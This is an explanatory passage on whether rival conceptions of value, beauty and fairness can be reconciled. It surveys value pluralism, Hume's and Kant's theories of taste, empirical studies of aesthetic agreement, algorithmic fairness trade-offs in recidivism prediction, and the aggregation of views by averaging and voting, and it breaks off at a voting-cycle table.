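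The formula gives everyone an exact weight, but people may not have one. A woman who gives her brother $700 might have been just as content with $650 or $750. She had to name an amount because the interviewer asked for one. Whether there is a correct amount, which everyone could accept on reflection, is a philosophical question.

### Berlin's value pluralism

Isaiah Berlin, a historian of ideas, argued that many conflicts between values have no single correct solution. In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), he rejected the old belief that all good things must be compatible. People value liberty, equality, justice and mercy for their own sake, and sometimes they can have more of one only by giving up some of another. A judge who shows mercy to a thief may have to give him less punishment than he deserves. The conflict would remain even if the judge knew everything about the case.

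This view is called value pluralism, and Berlin distinguished it from relativism. In *The Pursuit of the Ideal* (1988), he wrote that there are many values but not infinitely many, and that people can understand values they do not live by. A pacifist, for example, can see what Homer's warriors admired in courage. His view is therefore consistent with finding the same few values in most societies, ranked differently in each. Wong also thinks pluralism fits the ethnographic evidence better than extreme relativism or strict universalism.

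Pluralism alone does not rule out a common ranking. A shopper wants bread and soap for different reasons, but can still say how much of one she would give up for the other. People might likewise regard liberty and equality as separate values and still agree on how much liberty a given gain in equality is worth. A pluralist who thinks they could not agree, however long they reflected, must also claim that the values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them both.

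### A library, a clinic and ten more books

Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), offered a test for incommensurability that philosophers now call the small-improvement argument. Suppose a town has enough money to build either a library or a clinic. One councillor studies both plans carefully and concludes that neither is better. She might mean that they are equally good. Then a donor offers to give the library ten more books. If the two plans had been exactly equal, the books would make the library the better choice. The councillor agrees that the books improve the library plan, but she still doesn't think it is better than the clinic, so her judgment implies that the original plans were not equal.

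1. The library is neither better nor worse than the clinic.
2. The library with ten more books is better than the library without them.
3. The library with ten more books is not better than the clinic.
4. If the original library and the clinic were equally good, anything better than the original library would also be better than the clinic.
5. So the original library and the clinic are not equally good.

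If a scale gave each plan a number for its overall value, one number would be higher or the two would be the same. If the argument is right, neither plan is better and they are not equal, so no such scale could describe them correctly.

The clinic may be slightly better, though, and the councillor may be unable to tell because the two plans are so different. In that case, she would be right not to change her mind over ten books, since they would not close the gap. This objection is hard to rule out when a choice has complicated effects, but it is less convincing when someone compares two things she knows well, such as a cup of coffee and a cup of tea. She may like neither better and still not prefer a slightly more fragrant coffee to the tea, and it would be odd to tell her she is mistaken about which she likes more.

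John Broome has argued that when a councillor cannot rank a library against a clinic, the cause is vagueness. On his view, it can be indeterminate whether the library is better, just as it can be indeterminate whether a man with a little hair is bald. People could then agree on a more exact meaning of "better", as they might agree on a number of hairs. If the councillor is instead only ignorant, there is a correct ranking to discover. And if the values are incommensurable, anyone who wrote a definition that ranked every pair of plans would have to invent some of the rankings.

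Some comparisons are still possible. Everyone on the council would prefer a good clinic to a library with only one torn book. The two managers could agree that it would be wrong to let a stranger die to save a brother from a small embarrassment, even though they disagree about the job. A common conception of justice could therefore settle many cases but leave others unresolved.

### On a par

Ruth Chang accepts that neither plan need be better and that they need not be equal, but denies that this makes them incomparable. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), she argues that they may be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

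Chang's argument compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative than the other, and they do not seem exactly equal either, because a slight improvement in one would not make him the more creative. Chang then imagines Talentlessi, a very bad painter. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so a composer can be compared with a painter. Next she imagines a series of painters from Talentlessi to Michelangelo, each slightly more creative than the one before. Chang thinks that such a small difference cannot make Mozart comparable with one painter but not with the next. He is therefore comparable with every painter in the series, including Michelangelo. Since Mozart is not more creative than Michelangelo, less creative or equally creative, there must be another way for the two to compare.

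A familiar puzzle about baldness has the same form. Losing one hair never seems to make a man bald, but losing enough of them does. Small steps could add up in Chang's series as well. She replies that a hard comparison, unlike a vague one, leaves a question open after we decide. If we toss a coin to decide whether to call a man bald, there is nothing more to find out, but if the councillor tosses a coin and builds the clinic, she can still reasonably wonder whether she did the right thing. This reply has some force, but someone might feel the same unease if "better" were vague and a lot depended on the choice.

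If Chang is right, two towns could choose differently without either making a mistake. The same may be true of some disagreements about family and strangers. A shared definition of justice could allow for this by counting both choices as just. But such a definition would not help two people who must make one choice together, such as parents who disagree about which of their relatives to support.

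### One value underneath the rest

Monists hold that there is only one basic value. John Stuart Mill thought it was happiness, and argued in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that people need a common standard to decide between moral rules that conflict. On this view, honesty and kindness are both good because they usually make people happier, and someone who has to choose between them should ask which will produce more happiness in that case.

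Mill's followers can say that such choices feel difficult because the councillor can't foresee how much happiness the library or the clinic would bring. That is also why ten books make no difference to her judgment. They can explain her regret over the plan she gives up by the happiness lost to the people it would have helped. But her regret may not be only about the amount of happiness lost. If you take $20 instead of $10, you don't miss the $10, but if you save one friend instead of another, you have lost something that no quantity of the same good replaces. A monist can answer that each friend's happiness matters separately, even though both are happiness.

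Monists also disagree about what the one value is. Mill thought some pleasures were better in quality than others, which makes it harder to use happiness as a single measure. If Anne's pleasure in playing a flute were of higher quality than Bob's pleasure in owning his first toy, someone would have to decide how to weigh quality against quantity.

Curry and colleagues' theory resembles monism because they say one question lies behind all seven morals: "Does this behavior promote cooperation?" Wong doubts that cooperation is exact enough to choose between them. A manager who hires her brother strengthens cooperation within her family, while one who hires a stranger strengthens it among unrelated people. Wong adds that people admire some things, such as the beauty of a Confucian ritual or a person's freedom to live in her own way, for reasons other than cooperation. Curry and colleagues answer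 that these may be part of a fulfilling life without being part of morality. That keeps their theory of morality simple, but someone choosing between freedom and loyalty must still weigh two values.

### Values that support one another

Ronald Dworkin, in *Justice for Hedgehogs*, also denied that values conflict, but he did not reduce them to one. The title refers to an ancient Greek saying, made famous by Berlin, that the fox knows many things but the hedgehog knows one big thing. For Dworkin, the one big thing was the unity of value, the view that we understand each value correctly only when our accounts of all of them support one another.

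Liberty and equality seem to conflict when a government taxes the rich to help the poor. Dworkin argued that whether they do depends on what liberty is. If it is the freedom to do whatever one likes, every tax reduces it, but so does the law against murder, and nobody thinks that law wrongs the murderer. He thought liberty was better understood as the freedom to do what one likes with what is rightfully one's own. On that definition, a fair tax does not violate the taxpayer's liberty, because it takes only money to which she was not entitled.

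Dworkin gave a smaller example in which a colleague asks for your opinion of a book he has written, and you think it is bad. You seem forced to be either cruel or dishonest. Dworkin suggested thinking further about what kindness and honesty require, because telling him the truth may not be cruel. He also pointed out that being unable to find the right answer is different from knowing that there isn't one. On his view, the councillor who cannot choose between a library and a clinic can justifiably say she is uncertain. If she says that neither is better, she is making a separate claim, which needs an argument.

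This is a good reply to anyone who concludes too quickly from a hard choice that values are incommensurable. But Dworkin's treatment of the tax seems to hide a loss. The taxpayer can do less than she could before, and she may mind this whether or not we call it a loss of liberty. Another problem is that more than one set of values can fit together. Nozick could accept Dworkin's account of liberty and still conclude that the tax violates it, because he had a different view of what is rightfully the taxpayer's. Each philosopher's ideas of liberty, property and justice support one another, so mutual support does not show which philosopher is right.

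### Moore's open question

Suppose these difficulties disappeared and everyone agreed about which things are good and how to rank them. G. E. Moore, in *Principia Ethica* (1903), argued that they would still be unable to define the word "good". His argument can be applied to a definition based on cooperation:

1. Suppose "good" means "promotes cooperation".
2. Then anyone who understands the words and asks whether something that promotes cooperation is good is only asking whether something that promotes cooperation promotes cooperation.
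3. But the first question is open. People can understand both expressions perfectly well and still wonder about the answer.
4. So "good" does not mean "promotes cooperation".

Moore thought the same would happen with any other definition, whether it mentioned pleasure, evolution or what people want on reflection. He concluded that goodness, like yellow, is a simple property that cannot be analysed. We can explain what light waves do when someone sees yellow, but that does not tell a person who has never seen yellow what it looks like.

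William Frankena objected in 1939 that Moore assumed what he had to prove. Someone who defines "good" as "pleasant" believes that "Is pleasure good?" is a closed question, even if it looks open to others. A correct definition can also be surprising. Students may use "circle" for years before they learn that all the points on a circle are the same distance from its centre, and they may hesitate when they first hear this.

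Another reply is that the words do have different meanings, but this does not settle what goodness is. Boyd compares the case to "water", a word people could once understand while still wondering whether water was H2O. Goodness might likewise be identical with some property that people do not think of when they call things good.

This reply succeeds against Moore's claim that no such identity is possible, but it doesn't provide a way to find one. Chemists could collect samples of water and agree on how to test them, but people who disagree about whether loyalty to a brother is good in a particular case do not agree on a test. The Moral Twin Earth argument was also meant to show that "good" does not work like "water".

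Moore's argument matters less for a shared definition than it may seem. He distinguished the meaning of "good" from "the good", by which he meant all good things, and he thought philosophers could describe those things. A judge or a legislature would need only that description and a ranking to apply the word to new cases. Moore himself thought the most valuable things we know of are the pleasures of human company and the enjoyment of beautiful objects.

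## Is there a standard of beauty that everyone could accept?

People who value beauty as highly as Moore did can still disagree about which objects are beautiful. People repeat the proverb that there is no disputing about tastes, but they also argue about films, take advice from critics and ridicule their neighbours' furnishings.

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), the Scottish philosopher David Hume explained why people accept the proverb that there is no disputing about taste, but don't always apply it. The proverb seems right because a judgment of beauty expresses a feeling. Unlike an opinion about a matter of fact, a feeling of pleasure can't be false, because it refers to nothing beyond itself. A thousand people could therefore feel differently about one poem without any of them making a mistake. But hardly anyone takes a reader seriously who thinks John Ogilby, a minor seventeenth-century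 poet, is as good as Milton. Hume compared this to saying that a molehill is as high as the mountain on Tenerife. He thought people treat all tastes as equal when two works are close in merit, and forget the principle when the works are far apart.

Hume also noticed that people agree about beauty more in words than in practice. Every critic praises elegance and condemns affectation, because the words themselves express praise and blame. But when critics judge particular poems, they find that they meant different things by these words. Hume suspected that some of the apparent agreement about justice and other virtues also comes from language. Homer and the French writer Fénelon both admire prudence, for example, but Homer's prudent Ulysses enjoys telling lies, while Fénelon has Ulysses' son risk his life rather than tell one.

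### Hume's true judges

Hume looked for a standard in the people who judge, not in a list of features that beautiful things have. He thought that certain forms and qualities naturally please the human mind, but that many things can disturb the pleasure, as a fever spoils the taste of food. We take an object's true colour to be the one it has in daylight to a healthy eye. The standard of beauty is likewise the "joint verdict" of critics who are in a good condition to judge. Hume gives such critics five marks:

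1. Good sense, which lets them see how the parts of a work fit together and serve its purpose.
2. Delicacy, the ability to notice every ingredient of a work, even a faint one mixed with others.
3. Practice in the particular art, including more than one look at the same work.
4. Comparison with many other works. Someone who knows only crude ballads may take one of them for a masterpiece.
5. Freedom from prejudice, so that they can put themselves in the position of the intended audience and forget whether they like the author.

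He illustrates delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from a large cask. Both call it good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

The two men would have had better palates than the people who laughed even if nobody had emptied the cask, but the key made this easy to prove. Hume thought general rules of art could provide the same kind of proof in criticism. If a critic is unmoved by a fine passage in a poem, a better critic can get him to accept a principle by pointing to works he already enjoys, and then show that the principle applies to the passage. The first critic then has to conclude that he missed something. The rules come from experience of what has pleased people in many countries and ages,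 as Homer pleased Athens and Rome and still pleased Paris and London two thousand years later.

But the key proves only that there was leather and iron in the wine, not that they made it worse. Another drinker might detect the leather just as quickly and enjoy it. Hume must therefore also claim that people in good condition respond in much the same way to what they notice.

Hume thought that nobody is to blame for some differences in taste and that no standard can settle them. A reader may prefer Ovid's love poetry at twenty, Horace at forty and the historian Tacitus at fifty, because we choose favourite authors as we choose friends, for their likeness to ourselves. One person likes comedy best and another tragedy, and audiences tend to enjoy plays about manners like their own. In Hume's view, a critic with such preferences goes wrong only if he condemns every kind of writing except his favourite.

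Hume treated moral differences more strictly. He thought that a poem describing cruelty without any sign of disapproval is a worse poem for it, and that a reader has no duty to overlook the fault. This makes his standard of beauty depend partly on a standard of morals. Two critics with all five marks of a good critic could still disagree about a war poem because one admires the hero's revenge and the other finds it shameful.

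### Is the standard circular?

Hume's standard would be circular if it defined beautiful poems as the ones true judges admire, and true judges as the people who admire beautiful poems. Hume saw this problem and answered that whether a critic has the five marks of a true judge is a matter of fact. People may disagree about whether a critic has good sense or is free from prejudice, but they can argue from evidence, without first agreeing about any poem.

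This answer works well for practice, and fairly well for delicacy, since anyone can test a palate by mixing faint ingredients. It works less well for comparison, because a critic learns to compare by studying excellent works, and somebody must already have decided which works are excellent. Hume could rely on lasting fame to choose them, but fame depends partly on what schools teach and who the admirers are. For example, Hume thought it as absurd to rank John Bunyan with Joseph Addison as to rank Ogilby with Milton. Today far more people read Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress* than Addison's essays, and few critics would find it absurd to rank the two together. Hume could say that time has corrected a prejudice of his age, as he expected it to, but then no generation can be sure that its own critics have judged correctly.

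In *Hume's Standard of Taste* (2002), the philosopher Jerrold Levinson asked why a reader who enjoys bad novels should care what the true judges like, even if we could identify them. He answered that works which have pleased people across many ages and cultures can give unusually great pleasure, and that the people who appreciate those works best are good guides to other works that can give such pleasure. This gives the reader a reason to try what the judges recommend if she could come to enjoy it, but much less reason if her taste differs from theirs because of temperament.

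Hume also seems to take the option that Euthyphro rejected, since he says that beauty belongs to the feeling and not to the object. On this reading, a poem is beautiful because good judges enjoy it, given how human minds work. Others read him as treating the judges only as the best evidence of which poems are beautiful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* warns that his old-fashioned terms can lead to conflicting readings.

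On either reading, people might accept Hume's standard on reflection. Some philosophers hope that informed judges would similarly come to agree about morals. But Hume's standard describes a panel of critics, so anyone applying it would still have to ask the panel about each new poem.

### Kant's antinomy of taste

Immanuel Kant, in the *Critique of Judgement* (1790), argued that when we call something beautiful, we think everyone ought to agree, even though nobody can define beauty. He began by separating the beautiful from the agreeable. A woman who likes a wine can say that it is agreeable to her, and needn't mind if her friend dislikes it. If she calls a vase beautiful, she thinks her friend ought to find it beautiful too.

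According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology*, Kant held that a woman who judges a vase beautiful must see it and feel pleasure in it. Her pleasure must be disinterested, meaning it does not depend on wanting the vase for herself. No rule could compel a friend to agree with her. Even "roses are beautiful" does not count as a judgment of beauty in Kant's strict sense, because it generalises from pleasure in particular roses.

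These features produce what Kant called an antinomy, a pair of claims that both seem true and appear to contradict each other:

- **Thesis:** A judgment of beauty does not rest on concepts. If it did, people could settle disagreements about beauty by proof.
- **Antithesis:** A judgment of beauty does rest on concepts. If it did not, people could not even quarrel about beauty, because nobody could claim that others ought to agree.

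Kant's solution is that "concept" has a different sense in each claim. The thesis is that there is no determinate concept of beauty, with features we could check an object against, as we can check whether a figure is square. The antithesis is only that there is an indeterminate concept, which gives us no knowledge of the object and cannot support a proof. Both claims can then be true. Kant identified the indeterminate concept with the idea of the "supersensible", his term for something nobody can experience that underlies both the object and the person judging it.

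A reader who doubts that there is any such thing will not find this much help. Kant had another argument, which relies more on how the mind works:

1. To see a vase as green, a person's imagination has to organise what her senses take in, and her understanding has to apply the concept of green.
2. Sometimes imagination and understanding work in harmony without applying any particular concept. Kant called this free play, and thought that we feel it as pleasure.
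3. Free play requires only the abilities that everyone needs in order to know anything.
4. So a person whose pleasure in a vase comes from free play is entitled to expect everyone else to share it.

The encyclopedia describes the most serious objection as a dilemma. If free play occurs whenever we perceive something, everything should seem beautiful. If it occurs only with some objects, it depends on something beyond the abilities everyone shares, and people might differ in that. Henry Allison, a scholar of Kant, replies that the argument was meant only to establish that people can be entitled to demand agreement in general, not in any particular case. This may save the argument, but two people who disagree about whether a vase is beautiful still have no way to tell which of them is entitled to demand agreement.

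Even if the argument fails, Kant's view of taste matters for shared definitions. He wrote that "it is absolutely impossible to give a definite objective principle of taste", but he thought that people who judge beauty correctly ought to agree. If this position is coherent, failing to define a value word does not prove that any use of it is as good as another, and a proof that everyone ought to agree would not supply a definition. Kant did not apply this view to morals. He held that judgments about what is good do rest on concepts, so a sceptic who used his claim about taste to argue that justice has no definite objective principle would have to explain why justice is more like beauty than like goodness.

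### Delicate vases and new kinds of novel

Frank Sibley defended part of Kant's conclusion without the supersensible. In *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959), he argued that people need taste to apply words such as "graceful", "delicate" and "garish". Anyone with normal eyesight can see that a vase has pale colours and thin, curving lines. The vase's delicacy depends on these features, and the potter could destroy that delicacy by thickening the rim. But Sibley argued that no list of such features is enough to establish that a vase is delicate, because another vase that fits the same description might be insipid. The features can only rule a term out. For instance, a picture painted entirely in pale pastels cannot be garish. So a critic who wants to persuade someone points out details and makes comparisons until the other person sees the delicacy too.

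Peter Kivy replied in *Speaking of Art* (1973) that some aesthetic terms do have conditions of the kind Sibley ruled out. A critic may be able to establish that a piece of music is unified, for example, by showing how its themes develop from one short phrase. This is plausible for "unified", but it doesn't bring us much closer to defining "beautiful", since a unified piece can also be dull.

In *The Role of Theory in Aesthetics* (1956), published the same year as Gallie's paper, Morris Weitz made the related argument that "art" is an open concept. When a writer produces a book unlike any earlier novel, critics have to decide whether to call it a novel, and no existing rule settles the question. Weitz drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that the things we call games have no single feature in common, only overlapping similarities. He thought the same was true of art, and that a definition would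 wrongly close a concept that has to leave room for invention.

Maurice Mandelbaum answered in 1965 that Weitz had looked only for visible features. Members of a family may have no visible feature in common, but they share ancestors, and works of art might similarly share an origin or a purpose. George Dickie later proposed a definition of this kind, in which a work of art is roughly an artefact that someone presents, on behalf of the art world, for people to appreciate. This allows for any new style, so Weitz was probably wrong that invention rules out a definition. But Dickie's definition includes bad art as well as good, and people could all adopt it and still disagree about which works are beautiful.

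### How much taste do people share?

Psychologists have tried to measure how far people's tastes agree. Johannes Hönekopp (2006), in *Once More: Is Beauty in the Eye of the Beholder?*, had people rate the attractiveness of the same faces on two occasions. If some faces get higher ratings than others from people in general, the difference reflects shared taste. If one person rates a face higher than others do, and does so both times, the difference reflects private taste. Differences that appear only once count as error. The share of private taste is then

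*b* = *private* / (*private* + *shared*),

where each quantity is a variance, a measure of how widely ratings spread. A value of 0.5 means that the two kinds of taste matter equally, and Hönekopp's result for faces was close to that.

People disagree more about art than about faces. For *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (2016), Leder, Goller and colleagues asked 95 women to rate 100 faces for attractiveness and 100 abstract artworks for how much they liked them. Private taste accounted for 40% of taste in faces and 75% of taste in the artworks. The researchers told half of the women to ignore their own taste and judge as other people would. This changed the ratings of faces more than those of the artworks, perhaps because the women had a clearer idea of what others find attractive in a face.

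Edward Vessel and colleagues reported in 2018 that people agreed more about faces and landscapes than about buildings and artworks. A later study of twins and other pairs of people, *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared*, found the most agreement about scenes, less about faces, and the least about abstract images. *Consensus and contention in beauty judgment*, a review of such research, reports that individual differences commonly explain at least half of the variation in people's judgments. It also lists some widely shared preferences, such as those for curved outlines and symmetry, which researchers have found across cultures.

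One reason people disagree about beauty may be that art pleases them in several ways at once. *Aesthetic experience models human learning* gives the example of a listener who may enjoy a piece of music for its tempo, its harmony, the musician's skill or even the sadness it makes her feel. Two listeners could enjoy all of these and still prefer different pieces because they care more about some than others, much as people can agree on which things are good but rank them differently.

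These percentages depend on what the researchers show people, so they do not measure agreement about beauty in general. If Leder and colleagues had mixed masterpieces with careless scribbles, shared taste would probably have accounted for more of the variation, as Hume's remark about works of unequal merit suggests. The women rated how much they liked the artworks, which Kant would have distinguished from judging them beautiful. *Warm, lively, rough*, a study that compared art history students with other people, cautions that researchers cannot properly test differences between such percentages for statistical significance.

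Averages can make people seem to agree more than they do. Suppose that shared taste accounts for 25% of taste in abstract art, and ignore error. The ratings of any two people would then have a correlation of about 0.25, which is weak. If *r* is this correlation, the correlation between the average ratings of two groups of *n* people is

*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

For two groups of 50 people, this comes to 0.94. Two panels of 50 critics from the same population could therefore publish almost identical rankings, even though any two critics would often disagree. A joint verdict like Hume's could be very stable without showing that the judges share the same taste.

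### Can a judgment of beauty be correct?

Hume and Kant both thought that people ordinarily treat some judgments of beauty as better than others. Cova, Olivola and colleagues (2019), in *De Pulchritudine non est Disputandum*, tested this on 2,392 people in 19 countries. They asked each person to describe something very beautiful and then to imagine meeting someone who did not find it beautiful at all. Only 7% said just one of the two would be correct. Another 41% said both would be correct, and 52% said neither would, because it makes no sense to speak of correctness here.

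The first answer was the least popular in every region, with a share ranging from 4.8% in Europe to 22% in South and Southeast Asia. Regions differed more over the other answers. In East Asia, 54% said that both people would be correct, while in South America, 69% said that neither would.

The wording of the question explains some of this result. "I find this beautiful" and "I don't" can both be true, because each person is reporting their own response. Cova and colleagues tested this by asking 214 Americans either about a painting or about whether a distant tower was round. With similar wording, 70% said only one person could be correct about the tower, but 13% said so about the painting. When another group was asked about the plainer statement "This painting is beautiful", the figure rose to 23%. So the original question probably exaggerated how many people think nobody can be wrong about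 beauty, but most people still seemed to think so.

Contesi, Terrone and colleagues, in *The Problem of Taste to the Experimental Test*, reply that the study confirms only half of the old puzzle. Philosophers had noticed a conflict between what people say about taste and how they behave. Someone may say that nobody can be wrong about a painting and then argue about it as though somebody were. The study confirms what people say but doesn't test how they behave. Similarly, a manager may sincerely say that she opposes racism and still pass over job applicants whose names sound black, and a questionnaire about her beliefs would not reveal this.

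They are right about what the experiment tested, but people could behave this way without secretly believing that there is a correct answer. Cova and colleagues suggest that people may argue about a painting to change each other's attitudes to it. Emotivists, who think that moral judgments express feelings rather than state facts, explain moral arguments the same way. Accusing someone of bad taste may also be a comment on their character. Many people think it bad taste to enjoy a racist joke, even a funny one, because of what the enjoyment reveals about the person.

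### Different tastes and common rules

Two friends who disagree about a vase can each furnish a home as they like without settling the disagreement. But only one of Anne, Bob and Carla can take the flute home, and a government must either collect a school tax or not. Someone will have to live under a decision she thinks unfair, and she can reasonably ask for the reason behind it. If a judge told Carla that everyone ought to feel that giving the flute to Bob was right, but that no rule could express what made it right, she could not check the decision or predict the next one.

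People sometimes also need to make a shared decision about beauty. A town square may have room for only one statue, and everyone who crosses the square will see it. The town council can appoint a jury or hold a vote without first defining beauty, but it still has to decide whose opinions to count and how to combine them.

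## Can rival conceptions be written down exactly and combined?

To combine people's views about a statue or a tax, a council needs to know exactly what each view implies. Philosophers' accounts of justice are rarely that exact. For example, a council can't calculate Rawls's "proper balance" between competing claims. Statisticians have been more exact about one part of the subject, fairness in predicting what people will do, and have expressed several accounts of it as short formulas that anyone with the right records can compute. But people who accept the arithmetic still disagree about what is fair.

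### Two formulas for a fair prediction

Some American courts use COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black people high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that the label was equally reliable for both groups, since about the same proportion of Black and white defendants labelled high-risk went on to reoffend.

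Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the equality Northpointe defended leads to the kind of inequality ProPublica found. Her argument uses four quantities, which one calculates separately for each group:

- The base rate, *p*, is the proportion of the group who reoffend.
- The positive predictive value, PPV, is the proportion of people with a high-risk label who reoffend.
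- The false positive rate, FPR, is the proportion of people who do not reoffend but have a high-risk label anyway.
- The false negative rate, FNR, is the proportion of people who reoffend despite having a low-risk label.

For any tool and any group,

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

The formula can be derived by counting people. Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. Half of group A reoffends, and a fifth of group B does.

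| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Those of them with a high-risk label | 400 | 160 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Those of them with a high-risk label | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

In group A, the tool correctly labels 400 people high-risk. If 80% of the people with that label reoffend, another 100 people have the label but do not reoffend. They make up 20% of the 500 people in the group who do not reoffend. In group B, the same calculation gives 40 of the 800 people who do not reoffend, or 5%. A person who will not reoffend is therefore four times as likely to be labeled high-risk in group A as in group B.

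The court could instead require equal false positive rates, but it would then have to give up equal false negative rates or equal PPV. If it brought group A's false positive rate down to 5% and kept the PPV at 0.8, the tool would miss 80% of the reoffenders in group A and only 20% of those in group B. If it let group B's false positive rate rise to 20% and kept both false negative rates at 20%, half of the high-risk labels in group B would be wrong, compared with a fifth in group A.

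Chouldechova used records of 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Within two years, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended. These base rates are open to dispute because recidivism is usually measured by new arrests, so a difference between groups may partly reflect whom the police choose to arrest.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that give each person a probability instead of a label. The first of their three conditions, calibration within groups, requires that 30% of the people in each group with a score of 30% reoffend, and likewise for every other score. The second requires that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and the third requires the same for people who do not reoffend. If the base rates differ, only perfect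 predictions can meet all three conditions. The proof applies however the scores are produced, so replacing the tool with a human judge would not remove the conflict.

### When the conflict disappears

A tool can have the same PPV, FPR and FNR in two groups if the groups have the same base rate or if it predicts perfectly. Chouldechova's formula also allows a third case, in which the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in both groups but never wrongly labels anyone high-risk. Its PPV is then 1 and its FPR is 0 in both groups, whatever their base rates.

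Better information can also reduce the conflict without removing it. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, studied scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole, though not necessarily for each group. They added up the violations of Kleinberg and colleagues' three conditions, giving each a weight, and showed that

total unfairness = mean squared error × difference in group membership.

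The last term is the difference between a group's share of the people who reoffend and its share of the people who do not. More accurate predictions reduce the total. Adjusting the scores without changing their accuracy only exchanges one kind of unfairness for another, and making them less accurate increases the total. However, the total is a net figure, so it may be small even when there are two large violations that offset each other. Elzayn and Goldin also found that the conflict can disappear when the outcome is a quantity, such as income, rather than a yes or no.

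So missing knowledge contributes to this dispute, although nobody can predict perfectly who will commit a crime. People could also agree to overlook small differences. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) describes experiments on 18 real datasets that produced many models that were approximately fair by several of the conflicting measures. With Broward County's base rates, a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2, the false positive rates would be about 21% and 13%. A court that tolerated gaps of up to ten percentage points could call this fair by every measure, but someone would have to justify that threshold.

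Smola and Smola (2026) write in *The Pokémon Theorem* that researchers had already proposed several incompatible definitions of fairness for educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s. They argue that the dispute never ends because no finite list of statistical tests can certify that a model is fair. If the data for two groups differ at all, a model can pass every test on the list and still fail another. This is a strong result about detecting differences, but it counts against a definition of fairness only if every difference matters. Someone who thinks fairness requires equal false positive rates has already said which difference matters to her.

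### Are these measures conceptions of fairness?

The formulas seem to express recognisable ideas. If a score is calibrated, a judge has no reason to treat two people with the same score differently because of their group. If error rates are equal, people who go on to behave the same way are equally likely to be mislabelled, whatever their group. But if some of these measures had nothing to do with fairness, the results would not show that conceptions of fairness conflict. Robert Long argued in *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness, and Brian Hedden rejected a much longer list of measures.

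In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) imagines that everyone gets a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads and is randomly assigned to one of two rooms. A predictor reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above one half. In room A, 12 people have coins with a 75% chance of heads and 8 have coins with a 12.5% chance. In room B, 10 people have coins with a 60% chance and 10 have coins with a 40% chance. If the coins land heads at exactly the labeled rates, each room has 10 heads and 10 tails, so the base rates are equal.

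The predictor wrongly predicts heads for 30% of the people in room A whose coins land tails, and for 40% of those in room B. It misses 10% of the heads in room A and 40% in room B. It violates ten of the eleven statistical criteria that Hedden discusses, all except calibration within groups. Yet it uses the only relevant information and ignores which room people are in, so nobody has grounds for complaint. Hedden concludes that fairness does not require any of the ten, although violating one may be evidence that something is wrong.

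Hedden, like Socrates, needs only one counterexample, because he is attacking the claim that fairness always requires a certain equality. He acknowledges that a room is unlike a race, since nobody has oppressed the people in room B and being in the room has not affected their coins. A critic might therefore say that fairness requires equal error rates only between groups with a history of that kind. According to a paper summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Hedden's example does not apply to most automated decision systems now in use, and the criteria might be necessary for some of them.

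Other philosophers doubt calibration, the one criterion Hedden kept. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that people do not think a lack of calibration makes ordinary hiring unfairly biased, and that there is little reason to judge an algorithm differently. In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) propose a weaker criterion that keeps some of calibration's attractions and is compatible with equal error rates.

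The right measure may depend on what happens to people labeled high-risk. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal false negative rates may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second examination, since the harm falls on the people it misses. If a court uses the label to detain people, equal false positive rates matter more, because the harm falls on those wrongly detained. Calibration makes the score usable for a doctor who applies one threshold to every patient.

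All these measures compare groups with each other, which may be too narrow. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) asks whether detaining people because of a COMPAS score would be just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. The people detained would still lose their liberty for crimes they had not committed. He thinks fairness measures can at best help diagnose problems, and that how strongly to correct a disparity is a question of values that people have to argue about politically.

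### Averaging

Even if everybody could state their conception of fairness exactly, a government would still need a way to combine these conceptions. The simplest way is to average them. When a lottery gives one worker $6 and another nothing, a libertarian lets the winner keep the $6 and an egalitarian gives each worker $3. The average gives the winner $4.50 and the loser $1.50, which neither the libertarian nor the egalitarian thinks is fair.

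Averages can also contradict what most people want. Suppose the two potters earned $18 from their bowls. An egalitarian would give the first potter $9, a meritocrat $10.80 and a libertarian $6. The average is $8.60, which leaves $9.40 for the second potter. The second potter therefore gets more money despite making fewer bowls, which only the libertarian thinks is fair.

People might accept an average as a compromise, because everyone moves part of the way toward the others. But averaging gives them a reason to exaggerate. If the egalitarian said that the loser of the lottery should have all six dollars, the average would be $3 each, which is what she wanted from the start. Somebody would also still have to decide whether everyone's opinion should count equally.

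Averaging also needs numbers, so it can't combine three opinions about who should own a flute. Anne, Bob and Carla could take turns with it, but a libertarian would see that as taking Carla's property for part of the week.

### Majorities that go in a circle

Voting does not need numbers, since people only have to say which option they prefer. Suppose three equally large groups rank the children as follows:

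| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarians | Bob | Anne | Carla |
| Utilitarians | Anne | Carla | Bob |
| Libertarians | Carla | Bob | Anne |

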